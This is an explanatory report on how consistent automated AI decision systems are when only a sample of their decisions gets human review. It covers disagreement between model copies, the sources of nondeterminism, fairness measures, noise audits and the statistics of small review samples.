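# Keeping automated AI decisions consistent when only a sample is reviewed

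## Automated decisions, sampled review and the meaning of consistency

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide individual cases, such as whether a claimant receives a benefit, an insurer pays for an operation, a job application goes forward or a reported post stays online. Organisations automate more of these decisions than their staff could check one by one, so reviewers examine a small share and draw conclusions about the rest. This is called sampled review, and the share they examine is the review rate. Reviewers do this partly to find out whether the decisions are consistent, meaning that people in the same position under the rules get the same answer.

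A decision system is an AI model or an automated rule set, together with its instructions and data sources, that decides individual cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, applies the same analysis to both types in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A busy organisation runs many copies of its decision system in parallel, where a copy is one running instance that should be identical to the others.

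### From the arrival of a case to an appeal

A benefit claim arrives as a form, usually with documents and some free text. The decision system picks out the facts its rules depend on, such as age, income, savings and medical evidence, and may fetch others from outside databases. It applies its rules or instructions to those facts and produces an outcome. A letter then goes out with the decision, and a payment starts or stops.

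Some systems can pass a case to a person before that last step. *Prior authorisation* is an insurer's advance approval of a treatment. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own product, describes a system that either approves a request or escalates it to a person. The EDPS recommends a similar handover for welfare claims with unclear facts, such as when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. It also warns against assuming that the handover will happen, because a system can register high uncertainty and still decide the case if its designers gave it no way to defer.

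People can review a decision before it is issued, after it is issued, or on appeal. Only early review can stop a wrong decision from taking effect. *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice*, by Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray in The Regulatory Review, describes a US Social Security Administration (SSA) tool that reads draft decisions and flags more than 30 types of possible error. Review after a decision is issued comes late for the claimant, but it lets reviewers look for patterns across many files. Appeals depend on claimants coming forward, and Ho, Marcus and Ray argue that individual appeals will therefore leave many errors undetected if an agency errs wholesale.

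Staff time limits how much an agency can review. *Social Security Disability* (2017), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the Social Security Administration (SSA) ran five types of quality review on its appeal judges' decisions, at a cost of at least $11 million in fiscal year 2016. The SSA curtailed two of the five that year so that staff could help decide claims faster.

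Suppose an agency issues 1,000,000 automated decisions a year and people review 10,000 of them, or 1%. At half an hour per file, the reviews take 5,000 hours, roughly three full-time jobs. Reviewing every decision would take about 300 full-time jobs. If 5% of the decisions are wrong, 50,000 people have a wrong decision, and a random 1% sample will contain about 500 of them. Correcting those 500 would leave the other 49,500 unchanged. Nearly all the value of the review therefore comes from finding the causes of errors and from what reviewers can infer about the 990,000 decisions they never open.

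### Consistent, accurate, or neither

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right under the governing rules. Consistency is the degree to which like cases receive the same decision, so a system that repeats the same error in like cases is consistent but inaccurate. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists accuracy and consistency as separate goals of quality review in its 2021 recommendation *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*.

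Suppose 1,000 claims fall into ten kinds, with 100 like claims in each, and every claimant qualifies. The disagreement rate is the chance that two like claims get different decisions.

| | Like claims get the same decision | Like claims get different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **90% accurate** | The system refuses all 100 claims of one kind and approves the other 900. Disagreement rate: 0 | The system refuses 10 claims of every kind, at random. Disagreement rate: about 18% |
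| **40% accurate** | The system refuses every claim of six kinds and approves the other four kinds. Disagreement rate: 0 | The system refuses 60 claims of every kind, at random. Disagreement rate: about 48% |

If a system approves similar claims with probability p, two separate decisions on such claims differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.9 and 48% for p = 0.4. Both systems in the upper row wrongly refuse 100 people, so their accuracy is the same, but the difference for claimants is large. The consistent system always refuses people with one kind of claim, while the erratic one refuses people at random, with the same one-in-ten risk for everyone.

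The disagreement rate sets a minimum for the error rate. Where the rules allow only one right answer, two like claims with different decisions contain exactly one error. If 18% of pairs disagree, at least 9% of decisions are therefore wrong, even if nobody knows which ones. (The true error rate in the example is 10%, because both decisions are wrong in about 1% of pairs.) A disagreement rate of zero shows nothing about accuracy, because a system that is always right and one that is always wrong would both produce it.

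When a system decides an amount of money, its awards can be correct on average even if every one of them is wrong. If each claimant should get £100 a week and the system pays half of them £80 and the other half £120, the agency still spends the correct total.

An organisation has to compare similar cases to find out whether they get similar decisions, because comparing groups does not show this either. The Anterior evaluation defines fairness as an equal error rate across groups of patients, measured against the verdicts of trained human reviewers. The erratic system in the upper row would pass this test because its errors are spread evenly across groups, while the consistent system would fail if the kind of claim it always refuses came mostly from one group.

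HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, was consistently wrong for years about how much state pension people received. Its rules count a year of state pension as 51 weeks at the current rate plus one week at the previous year's rate, but its systems used 52 weeks at the current rate. In *Are you paying the right amount of tax on your state pension?*, an article for the consumer group Which?, Flanagan traces the error to a 2010 change in PAYE, the scheme that collects tax at source, and reports that 1.4 million pensioners overpaid through PAYE in 2024–25. HMRC admitted the error to a parliamentary committee after a newspaper investigation. Law360's *Gov't Forced To Hand Back £19M After Pension Tax Errors* puts the bill at £19 million for around 3.2 million taxpayers, or about £6 each. A reviewer comparing two such pensions would have found the same figure for both and no reason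 for concern, because only checking the figure against the rule could expose the error.

### What makes two cases alike

Cases are alike when they share every fact that is relevant under the governing rules, even if they differ in other ways, such as the claimant's name, the order of the documents or the quality of the prose. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a survey of fairness measures, connects the modern form of the idea that like cases deserve the same treatment to Aristotle's conception of justice as consistency.

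That modern form comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They treat a decision system as a function M that assigns to each case x a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes. They also assume a distance d(x, y) between any two cases, which runs from 0 for cases that are the same for the task at hand to 1 for cases that are entirely different. A system treats similar cases similarly if, for every pair,

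D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, D can simply be the gap between the two chances of approval. In words, the difference between two outcomes may not exceed the distance between the two cases.

Two benefit claims might differ only in wording. One claimant writes that she has to stop and rest after 20 metres, the other that she cannot walk more than 20 metres without a break. The claims do not differ in any way that matters under the benefit rules, so the distance between them is 0 and the consistency rule requires equal chances of approval. A system that approves the first phrasing 95% of the time and the second 80% of the time breaks the consistency rule by 0.15.

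Next, suppose that a benefit is closed to anyone with savings above £16,000, and that two claims are identical except that one claimant has £15,900 and the other £16,100. The text is almost the same, and the sums differ by little more than 1%. A distance based on either measure would be close to 0, so the inequality would rule out approving one claim and refusing the other, which is the only correct pair of decisions. The distance has to be 1 because the rules require opposite outcomes, and someone who knows the rules has to supply that fact because no formula does.

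Dwork and colleagues call justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and they expect that in practice it will be "society's current best approximation to the truth". They want it to be public and open to revision, and they imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it, so that the body being scrutinised does not define similarity for itself. Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, uses a less demanding arrangement, proposed by earlier researchers, in which auditors look at pairs of people and their outcomes and flag the pairs that seem unfair to them, without stating a distance. A violation is then a gap in outcomes that exceeds the auditor's unstated distance by more than a set tolerance. This suits reviewers, who can often recognise an unfair pair more easily than they can write down a general measure, but it means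 nobody else can inspect the distance an auditor is using.

Even with a good distance, the inequality only limits how much outcomes may differ and never requires them to differ. If the distance between the two savings claims is set at 1, a system that ignores the savings limit and approves both claims still complies. So does a system that gives every applicant the same answer. Dwork and colleagues note that this solution is always available, and *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes it as clearly unfair. The original framework uses a separate measure of loss to pick a useful system from among the compliant ones, and for a benefits agency, accuracy serves that purpose.

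The inequality also limits differences in the probability of approval, not in the decisions claimants receive. If two like claims each have a 70% chance of approval, the gap between their chances is 0 and the system complies, but the two decisions, if made independently, will differ 42% of the time. Dwork and colleagues allow randomised decisions by design, which may do no harm in advertising, their main example. An agency that owes like claimants the same decision needs their chances to be both equal and close to 0 or 1.

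The inequality must hold for every pair of cases, and *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that no method that works from a sample can guarantee this. The agency's 1,000,000 decisions form about 500 billion pairs. The 10,000 reviewed decisions form about 50 million pairs, so a review rate of 1% covers about 0.01% of the comparisons. If two claimants have similar cases but receive different decisions, the chance that a random sample includes both files is about one in 10,000.

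### Many officials, or many copies of one model

Human officials are not very consistent themselves. GAO estimated how often the SSA's roughly 1,500 appeal judges would allow a typical disability claim, holding constant the characteristics of claimants, judges and offices that might explain the differences. The allowance rate differed by as much as 46 percentage points between a judge near the strict end of the range and one near the generous end. This gap narrowed by 5 percentage points between 2007 and 2015, and officials credited better quality assurance and training. As of January 2026, GAO still had an open recommendation that the SSA publish measures of how accurate and consistent these decisions are.

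Judges seem to differ partly in their reasoning, not just in how generous they are. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted predictive models to the decisions of single judges and then tried each model on other judges' cases. Several models explained one judge's decisions about equally well, but none of them worked for two of that judge's colleagues. Other pairs of judges appeared to share a logic, at least on some cases.

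Errors of this kind are scattered among claimants. Suppose that 200 officials share 1,000,000 claims equally, and that one of them misreads the rule for a kind of claim that makes up 2% of the caseload. About 100 claims go wrong, and the official's figures for that kind of claim will differ noticeably from everyone else's. If a model that decides all the claims has the same misreading, 20,000 go wrong, and there are no colleagues' figures to compare. This is a shared error, a mistake that every copy of the model makes on every case of a certain kind because all the copies have the same flaw. Copies of one model do give different decisions on some cases, but they all give the same wrong decision where they share an error. The total number of mistakes need not be higher than before, since each of the 200 officials may have a different misreading, but the mistakes now fall on the same sort of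 claimant, who will probably be refused again on reapplying.

Models built by different developers also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three such models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of test results and 42% on another, roughly double the baseline rates or more. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more. Forecasting and test questions are quite different from benefit claims, so the exact figures will not carry over. But if separately built models share errors this often, copies of one model are unlikely to catch each other's mistakes.

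Researchers disagree about whether this uniformity does more harm than good. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and co-authors (2022) tested whether decision-makers who share components end up giving bad outcomes to the same people. Sharing training data reliably had that effect, but sharing an underlying model gave mixed results. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry is overstated. Their main argument is that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants go without one whether employers use one algorithm or many. This argument does not carry over to benefits, because the number of awards is not fixed. A wrongful refusal does not pass the money to someone else, and the claimant has no second agency to try.

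Their point that discrimination and other faults might be easier to detect and remove when outcomes trace back to a single algorithm carries over better. HMRC's checks on Child Benefit, a payment to parents, support the claim about removal. In August 2025 HMRC began a large rollout of a scheme that used airline travel data to find claimants who had left the country, but it dropped an early check of tax records that its pilot had included. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. More than 8,000 eligible people lost their payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* (2026). The problem surfaced in mid-October, and HMRC restored the check within weeks. It reinstated some payments automatically, while other claimants confirmed their eligibility by telephone.

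## How often copies of one AI system disagree, and why

Copies of one decision system share their errors, but they also give different answers on some files. An organisation can measure how often this happens by comparing the decisions with each other, without knowing the right answer to any case. The meaning of the result depends on what the tester changed between runs.

### Three tests of consistency

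In a repeat test, the tester sends the same file through the system several times and changes nothing. If the answer changes, the outcome depends on something outside the file.

In an immaterial-change test, the tester alters something the rules treat as irrelevant, such as the claimant's name, the order of the documents or the phrasing of a sentence. The decision should stay the same. The baseline is the rate of disagreement on identical files, measured in the repeat test. If identical files get different answers 6% of the time and reworded files 8% of the time, the rewording accounts for only about 2 percentage points.

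In a material-change test, the tester alters one fact that the rules treat as relevant. The decision should change only if that fact was decisive in this file. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, give the example of a rule that requires both residency and employment. If an applicant has a job, evidence that she lives abroad should reverse an approval. If she has no job, she should be refused wherever she lives. The researchers edit one piece of evidence, keep the rule and the other facts fixed, and use the rule to work out what the decision should be. Some edits delete, reverse or weaken the evidence, while paraphrases and irrelevant additions serve as controls and should not change the decision.

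Language models are not good at telling which facts are decisive. Even the model that Zhang and colleagues trained for this purpose, which beat all six alternatives, was right only 68% of the time. A tester therefore probably needs someone who knows the rules to confirm the expected answers. The effort is worthwhile because a system that refuses everyone gets perfect results on the other two tests, and its fault shows up only in a material-change test.

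### The noise audit

Organisations can also test their human deciders by having several of them judge the same files independently, then comparing their answers file by file. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularised this method in their 2021 book *Noise* and call it a noise audit. Noise is their word for unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be identical.

*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiotherapy, sets out the arithmetic:

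mean squared error = bias² + noise²

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias is the average error. Level noise comes from deciders who are consistently stricter or more generous than their colleagues. Pattern noise comes from deciders who react differently to particular files.

Suppose that two officials each set a weekly award for the same two claimants, and that both claimants should get £100.

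| | Claimant 1 | Claimant 2 | Official's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official A** | £110 | £130 | £120 |
| **Official B** | £110 | £90 | £100 |

The average award is £110, so the bias is £10. The officials' own averages are £10 above and £10 below that, so the level noise is £10. If the officials differed only in generosity, A would award £120 twice and B £100 twice. Each actual award differs from those amounts by £10, so the pattern noise is also £10. The squares of the bias, level noise and pattern noise add up to 300, which is the average of the four squared errors (100, 900, 100 and 100).

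The audit would reveal both kinds of noise even if nobody knew that the right amount was £100, but it would not reveal the bias. If the right amount had been £110, the table would look the same and the bias would be zero.

People also judge the same file differently on different days, for instance because they are tired or short of time. The book calls this occasion noise and counts it as part of pattern noise. When an organisation replaces its officials with copies of one model, level noise should nearly disappear, since no copy is consistently stricter than the others. The remaining noise is mostly occasion noise. Errors that all the copies share count as bias, so a noise audit of the copies cannot detect them.

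NTU Singapore's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary of a 2025 study by Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, reports that people varied widely on identical scenarios, while language models mostly gave the same answer each time. But the models reacted more sharply than people to small changes in a scenario. A good result on the repeat test is therefore weak evidence of how a system will do on the immaterial-change test.

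### What disagreement implies about errors

The formula for two similar claims also applies to two runs on one file. If each run returns yes with probability q, the runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which peaks at 50% when q is 0.5. If each case has one right answer, the error rate must again be at least half the disagreement rate.

The true figure can be well above that minimum, depending on how the disagreement is spread across claims. An agency with 1,000,000 claims might have a disagreement rate of 4%. If every claim has the same small risk of a stray answer, the minimum number of wrong decisions is about 20,000. If the system always gives the same answer on 92% of claims and picks between two answers at random, with equal odds, on the other 8%, the disagreement rate is still 4%, but about 40,000 decisions are wrong. Most of the measurements below are closer to the second case.

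Two different decisions may both be lawful where the rules leave room for discretion, so two copies can disagree without either making an error. The claimants are still treated differently by chance.

### Why copies disagree

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

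Lowering the temperature reduces disagreement between copies but doesn't eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare the same pairs of texts repeatedly. At temperature 1, just under 14% of each model's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict. At temperature 0, this fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

Many current services do not allow a temperature of 0. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested seven commercial models in October 2026, each through two suppliers. Eight of the fourteen services rejected a temperature of 0, and four more accepted it but, according to the provider's documentation, ignored it.

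#### Arithmetic that depends on other users

Even at temperature 0, the same request can produce different text because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives a simple example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

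Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. A different order can change the results, usually by a tiny amount. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, even a tiny change can decide which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order however many requests the server processes together, all 1,000 texts were identical. Without such software, an automated decision on a claim can depend on how busy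 the server was when the claim arrived.

Suzuki ran a similar comparison on a task that ends in a verdict, with eight senders using one server at once. With batch-independent arithmetic, every output was identical. Without it, the text varied on 58 of 70 requests, but the verdict varied on only 5. Most numerical differences change the wording of an answer but not the decision.

Hardware has a comparable effect. When Suzuki moved the same system to a different type of graphics processor, 30 of 650 verdicts changed on identical input. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also traces differences to the type and number of processors. It reports that the problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because an early rounding difference can change all the reasoning that follows. Reducing the amount of reasoning may not help, though.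 When Suzuki set it to the minimum on the eight services that allowed this, more verdicts changed than before on seven of them.

#### Order and wording

Language models respond to features of a text that are irrelevant to the question. One of the two models Yagubyan tested favoured whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 comparisons.

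Informal language can have the same effect. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added social-media fillers to the text that models had to judge. About 2% of a GPT model's decisions flipped, and 12% of a Llama model's. The Llama model ran without random sampling, so the fillers alone caused its flips. Replacing the fillers with expressions from several regional varieties of English gave nearly the same rates. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested models that judge computer code. It left the code unchanged and added a distracting cue to the instructions. On one task, the accuracy of a GPT-based judge fell from 77% to 63%.

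Unlike random sampling, these effects are consistent. If a certain way of writing lowers a claimant's chance of approval, it does so every time. A repeat test cannot reveal this, because it uses the same wording each time.

#### Retrieved documents

Many systems search the file, or a library of guidance, and pass only the best-matching passages to the model. When Suzuki rebuilt an index in the search engine Elasticsearch from identical data, the results changed for 3 of 33 queries. The output of the software that turns scanned pages into text before the search also varied. With sixteen documents in process at once, the extracted text changed for 13 of 42 scanned documents. If one copy of a benefits system finds the consultant's letter and another does not, the two copies decide the same claim on different evidence.

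#### Model versions and suppliers

An organisation may run two versions of a model side by side during an upgrade, or buy the same model from two suppliers. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had two successive versions of Claude Sonnet grade answers from ten other AI models. The rankings based on their grades disagreed on the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs of models.

Even under one version name, behaviour can differ. In Suzuki's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its text on 31 of 70 requests through Anthropic's own service and on 2 of 70 through Amazon's. Its verdict changed on 4 requests and on none, a gap small enough to be chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs on any one day, yet on one or two requests the second day's verdict differed from the first day's. Someone who tested it for a single afternoon would have called it stable. (Faults in a provider's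 servers, which can affect some users and not others, are a further source of differences.)

#### Ambiguous rules

A vague rule can leave a system without a settled answer, and then any of the other causes can change its decision. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows this fairly directly. It used a model called Jev, which returns a verdict and a probability, to check five times whether students' answers met marking criteria. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, all in cases where the average probability that the answer met the criterion was between 0.4 and 0.6.

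In one request, Suzuki asked whether a study of a blood glucose meter had used at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. Claude Opus 5.5 answered five times on the same day: "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. For the two opposite answers, it cited different studies in the same document, and the requirement did not specify which study it applied to. Voting among several runs or deterministic computation could settle the answer for that file, but two similar files with different wording might still get opposite answers until someone clarifies the requirement.

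### What repeat tests have measured

Most published repeat tests cover AI models that grade text, not systems that decide claims, because developers use such graders to compare their products. These graders often choose the better of two answers that other models wrote. An agency cannot infer its own disagreement rate from these results, but they show how widely the rate can vary and what drives it.

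Ayyagari had one fixed version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at temperature 0, compare the same 50 pairs of answers ten times. On average, two runs gave different verdicts on 6.4% of the pairs. All ten runs agreed on 40 of the pairs, and on the other ten, two runs differed 32% of the time.

Yagubyan had two models compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each. A single run matched the model's own majority verdict 86% of the time, while the two models' majority verdicts matched each other on 22 of the 29 pairs, or 76%. It is plausible that a model agrees with itself more than with another model, but 29 pairs are too few to establish this, because the 95% confidence interval around the 76% runs from about 58% to 88%. Two runs of the same model would also agree with each other less than 86% of the time, since either run may differ from the majority.

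In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four models answer yes-or-no questions about texts written for personnel departments, such as whether a performance review had a constructive tone or stayed within 200 words, and found more than 99% agreement between runs. The models' reasons varied much more. On questions that involved counting, as few as 19% of runs gave the most common justification. A model that counts 155 words on one run and 170 on the next will answer yes both times, since both are under the limit. A claimant who asked such a system to explain a refusal might get a different explanation each time.

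Two more studies involve sorting documents against stated criteria, which is closer to claims work. In Suzuki's study, each service judged 70 requests five times a day on two days, deciding whether public documents about medical devices met a requirement. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided twice which of 1,131 research records to keep for a literature review.

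The studies measure agreement in different ways, so the table gives each result as the chance that two runs on the same item differ. The figures for Yagubyan and Shergadwala are converted from the published ones.

| Study | Task | Repeats | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shergadwala | Yes-or-no checks on personnel texts | Several runs, four models | Under 2% |
| Ayyagari, first experiment | Pick the better of two answers | 50 items, 10 runs, temperature 0 | 6.4% |
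| *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* | Keep or drop a research record | 1,131 items, 2 runs | 8.3% |
| Suzuki | Does a document meet a requirement? | 70 items, 5 runs a day | 0% to 13.7%, depending on the service |
| Yagubyan | Pick the better of two similar answers | 29 items, 50 runs, temperature 1 | Roughly 14% to 21% |

Much of the spread probably comes from how close the cases were. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which the models scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so there was often no right answer. Shergadwala's questions mostly had clear answers. That study also left out conditional instructions ("if eligible, do X"), and benefit rules consist largely of these. A single model's result can also change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 differed between runs 2.9% of the time in a pilot by Ayyagari and 0.13% of the time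 in the main study, which compared the answers with those of a fixed older model and also changed the output format.

Settings explain another part of the disagreement. Yagubyan used temperature 1 and shuffled the order of the two answers, so those figures reflect both random sampling and sensitivity to order. At temperature 0, agreement with the majority verdict rose from 86% to about 95%.

How often copies disagree also depends on the model. On identical tasks, the rates for Ayyagari's four graders ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) repeated 200 items five times and found that agreement with the most common judgment ranged from 82.5% for Mistral Large to 96% for Claude Opus 4.5, though those two figures are based on only about 15 items each.

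Decision models such as Jev, which return a choice and a probability, usually make the same choice when given the same item again. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 items twice to five of these models. Four made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so on 96% of items. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) used about 1,270 exam questions and found that 92.3% to 100% of answers stayed the same over three runs, depending on the model. But the probabilities often changed, and Jev returned exactly the same numbers for only 36% of the 50 repeated items. Such changes can reverse a close decision, so an agency with many borderline claims should expect more reversals than these tests suggest.

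Suzuki's company built the deterministic system that the paper recommends, so it has an interest in showing that commercial services vary. However, the paper publishes every response, so others can check the counts. It also warns that identical answers are weak evidence of consistency, since five in a row to one request rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run.

The literature-review study shows why an organisation might not notice these disagreements. GPT-5.4 kept 493 records on the first run and 509 on the second, and its overall performance was nearly the same. An organisation that tracked only the share of records kept would have seen it change by little more than one percentage point. Yet the two runs gave different decisions on 94 records. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, 29 were kept on one run but not the other.

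### An audit of AI hiring

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) applies both the immaterial-change and the material-change test to decisions about people, in an audit of résumé screening. The researchers prepared 210 résumés for 14 jobs in fields from information technology to medicine, giving each résumé a known pattern of required and preferred qualifications. Fifteen experts in those fields reviewed the job descriptions and the paired versions of the résumés, and checked that the version meant to be stronger was stronger.

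Four language models then assessed the résumés in six formats: a pass-or-fail decision, a grade on an ordered scale, a numerical score, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates and a ranking of several.

Changing the candidate's name made little or no difference in any of the models. The names were associated with race, ethnicity and, for Indian surnames, caste. Earlier audits that the paper reviews found racial and gender disparities in other models, so an employer cannot assume its own system would do as well.

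The format made more difference than the name. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. Some of that is unavoidable, because a pass-or-fail decision changes only when the candidate crosses the threshold. But it makes high consistency harder to interpret. If a screening system gives the same answer to a stronger and a weaker version of one résumé, it will look consistent on a repeat test, partly, perhaps, because it fails to detect the difference.

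When the models chose between two candidates, the order of the résumés significantly affected which one they picked. Two equally qualified applicants could therefore get different results because of the order of their files, and a repeat test that always uses the same order would not detect the effect.

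## What a small random sample can and cannot show

An agency can run its decision system on one file a hundred times at little cost, but a reviewer needs about half an hour to check one decision against the rules. The agency with 1,000,000 decisions a year therefore reviews only 10,000. Suppose it draws a simple random sample, so every decision has a 1% chance of selection. Suppose also, for now, that reviewers notice every error in the files they open.

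Random selection justifies conclusions about the unreviewed files. Statistics Canada's *Sample design*, a guide for survey planners, calls for random selection in which every unit has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. If reviewers pick files by judgment instead, the agency has to assume that those files are representative, an assumption that is often false according to the guide.

### The number reviewed matters more than the share

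Suppose the reviewers find 500 errors in 10,000 files, an error rate of 5%. Another random sample might have contained 480 errors or 515. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the error rate found and n is the number of files reviewed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% confidence interval. If the agency drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Here the standard error is 0.22 percentage points, and the interval runs from 4.6% to 5.4%, or from about 46,000 to 54,000 wrong decisions a year.

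The total number of decisions does not appear in the formula and matters only through a small correction. If the agency reviews a share f of all decisions, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − f), because the reviewed files are no longer uncertain. PEAS's *Finite Populations Corrections*, part of an online course in survey analysis, calculates that reviewing 1 in 100 decisions reduces the standard error by 0.5% and reviewing 1 in 10 by 5%. It advises ignoring the correction when the share is below 5%.

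The table shows the margin of error (half the width of the interval) for an agency that finds errors in 5% of the files it reviews.

| Decisions a year | Reviewed | Review rate | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200 | 1% | ±3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% | ±3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | ±0.43 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | ±0.43 |

If a small agency and a large one each review 1% of their decisions, their margins of error can differ by a factor of seven. A public promise to review 1% of decisions therefore does not determine how precisely the agency will know its error rate.

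PEAS says the finite population correction applies only to statements about the fixed set of cases from which the sample came. An agency that reviews half of this year's decisions can use the correction when estimating this year's errors, but not when predicting how the system will decide next year's claims.

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of files reviewed. To halve it from 0.43 to 0.21 points, the agency would have to review 40,000 files instead of 10,000, which would take 15,000 more hours.

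Asking about particular kinds of claim also divides the agency's sample of 10,000 into many small samples. The usual formula for confidence intervals, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, works badly on small ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed this with simulated tests of language models. With 100 items per test, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and intervals from smaller samples did so even less often.

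Suppose reviewers open 40 files of one kind and find one error. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of −2.3% to 7.3%, which includes impossible negative values. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0.4% to 12.9%. The agency cannot tell from those 40 files whether the system's error rate on this kind of claim is far below or far above the 5% average.

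### What a sample without errors rules out

If reviewers find no errors, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never errs. A better approach is to calculate how high the error rate could be before a sample with no errors became very unlikely.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

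(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. The upper limits on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

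If the agency finds no errors in 10,000 randomly chosen decisions, the upper limit on its error rate is 3 in 10,000, or about 300 wrong decisions in a million. If the rate were higher, there would be less than a one in twenty chance of finding no errors in a sample of that size.

If reviewers check 1% of decisions and find no errors, the upper limit is about 300 errors for a group of any size. For example, a group of 20,000 claims gets about 200 reviews. If all are clean, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 in 200, or 1.5%, which is 300 of the 20,000 claims. The 300 errors that the whole sample cannot rule out might therefore all belong to one kind of claim. In a group of fewer than 300, a clean result does not even rule out that every decision is wrong.

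The error limits for separate groups do not add up to the limit for the whole caseload. Suppose a caseload has 50 kinds of claim, with 20,000 claims of each kind, and all 10,000 reviews are clean. Any one kind could then contain up to 300 errors, but it is very unlikely that all of them do. Adding these limits gives 15,000, although the limit for the whole caseload is 300. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits in this way makes the result more pessimistic than the separate limits.

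Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that deliberately cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later calculations. They prefer to combine the sample with everything else that is known. That other knowledge can change what a clean sample means. For example, if earlier reviews found errors in 5% of files, a sample of 10,000 with no errors more likely means that the reviewers have stopped looking than that the system has become nearly perfect.

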